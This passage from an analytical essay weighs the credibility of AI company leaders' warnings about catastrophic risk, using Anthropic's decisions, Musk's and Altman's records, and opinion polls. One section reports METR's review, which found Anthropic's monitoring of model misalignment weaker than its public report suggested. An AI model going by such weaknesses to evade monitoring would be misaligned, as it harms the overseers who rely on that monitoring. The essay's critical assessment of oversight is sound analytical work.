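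| Stopped selling to companies under Chinese control | Short-term revenue | The policy, but not the amount |
| Dropped its promise to pause on its own | None, and it gained freedom | Both versions of the policy |

Anthropic's refusal to the Pentagon is the best evidence of the four, because the company suffered a public penalty for it and a rival took the contract. It shows that Anthropic will give up business for some principles, but these were privacy and human control of weapons, which a company could hold without fearing human extinction. The delay to Mythos is more relevant to catastrophic risk, but it is harder to tell how much revenue Anthropic gave up, because selected partners could use the models in the meantime and only Anthropic knows how much it would have earned by releasing them in February.

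Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thinks a company can be the best of the available alternatives and still fall short of what the situation demands. Amodei's list of good decisions supports the claim that Anthropic is better than other companies. But it cannot disprove that Anthropic falls short, which was what mostly concerned the signers of the statement.

### What an outside check adds

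Anthropic argued in a report that, as of July 2026, the risk of its models causing catastrophic harm through misalignment was low. On October 20 METR published its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training.

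If good training keeps the risk low, later models trained in the same way may be safe too. But if the risk is low because the models' abilities are limited, that reassurance will stop applying as they improve, and Amodei says they are improving drastically faster. METR also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

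METR had seen examples that Anthropic left out of its public report, and those examples led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic deserves some credit for showing unflattering material to a reviewer who was free to criticize it, since a company that expected to deceive people would avoid doing so. But anyone who relied on the public report alone could not have discovered the problem and would have trusted the monitoring too much.

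Outside review has limits. METR can judge only what the companies let it see. It can only publish its opinion, whereas the board of residents in Slovic's survey could shut down a nuclear plant. A company might also gain trust merely by announcing that it has evaluators. The public benefits if those evaluators can report bad news, as METR did in this review.

### Musk and OpenAI

Elon Musk was warning about AI by 2014, when he compared developing it to summoning a demon. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking all laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The same month he incorporated xAI, which released a chatbot, Grok, in November.

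Musk's signature is poor evidence that he was afraid of AI, because a pause would have held back OpenAI while his new company hired staff and bought chips. His warnings in 2014 are harder to dismiss, because he had no AI company of his own to protect. His support in 2024 for SB 1047, a stricter California bill, is also harder to dismiss, because the bill would have covered xAI. OpenAI opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes that weakened it, then wrote that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. The governor later vetoed it.

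Altman also warned about AI before he built it. In February 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI with Musk and others, he called superhuman AI "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In May 2023 he asked the Senate to create an agency that would license powerful models. Two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. He may have sincerely changed his mind, but the new position also suited OpenAI, which had products to release.

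OpenAI's record also includes a warning that looks exaggerated in hindsight. In 2019, when Amodei was its research director, the company withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, for fear that people would misuse it. It released the model nine months later after finding no strong evidence of misuse. As with the biologists' pause in 1974, the absence of harm does little to discredit people who said they were unsure. But critics have cited the episode ever since, and a company that raises such alarms about weak models will find it harder to be taken seriously when it warns about strong ones.

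The history of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI is a strong argument against building AI in order to make it safe. Musk and Altman founded OpenAI partly because they did not trust Google with AI. Amodei left OpenAI because he did not trust it and co-founded Anthropic, and Musk started xAI because he did not trust any of these companies. Each founder had a reasonable case for thinking he would be more careful than the others, but each new company added a competitor to the race. Fortune (2026) reports that Coxon found Anthropic's staff also believed they would be more careful than their competitors.

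### Believing the warning and distrusting the people who give it

In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (September 30, 2026), 73% of American adults were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

| Question | Strongest answer | Next answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concern that AI could threaten human survival | 38% very concerned | 35% somewhat concerned | 73% |
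| Distrust of AI company leaders | 45% no trust at all | 29% not so much trust | 74% |

These answers are compatible, because people can fear AI without trusting AI leaders, and may even distrust them for building something dangerous. Trust also covers more than honesty about extinction. Someone who thinks Amodei sincerely fears AI may still not trust him with jobs or personal data. In the *Politico* poll two weeks earlier, about half of respondents thought AI leaders believed their own warnings, twice the share who told Quinnipiac they had at least some trust in them.

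The totals do not show how concern and distrust are related. They add up to 147%, so at least 47% of respondents must have expressed both, but the overlap could be much larger. Possibly everyone who was concerned distrusted the leaders and almost nobody else did. It is also possible that everyone who was not concerned distrusted the leaders, along with only about 64% of those who were, which would make the people who feared AI the more trusting group. Quinnipiac would have to publish the answers to one question broken down by answers to the other to show which is closer to the truth. Even that breakdown would not show whether company leaders had caused the concern.

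In the same poll, 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, which suggests that people would accept such standards in place of a leader's word.

Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026) comes closer to testing how people react when someone warns about a technology he is building. Between March 23 and April 3, the firm recorded spoken answers from 1,087 American adults. It quoted Musk's statements that AI is an existential risk and more dangerous than nuclear warheads, then asked whether they trusted him to manage the risks. His warnings convinced many, but a majority did not trust him to manage the risks. Several pointed out, without prompting, that he was building what he warned about. A sizable minority thought his intelligence and record made him better suited to the job than most people.

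Most respondents knew too little about the AI companies to tell them apart. But when interviewers described what Anthropic had refused the Pentagon and how the government had punished it, both Republicans and Democrats praised the company, and one man said it "should get a medal". Because the interviewers supplied these details, the praise doesn't show that the public had noticed the refusal. The reactions to Musk and Anthropic are also hard to compare, because interviewers asked about sexualized images made by Grok and then quoted Musk's warnings, whereas their question about Anthropic described a sacrifice. They didn't ask whether Anthropic's stand made respondents more inclined to believe what it says about extinction.
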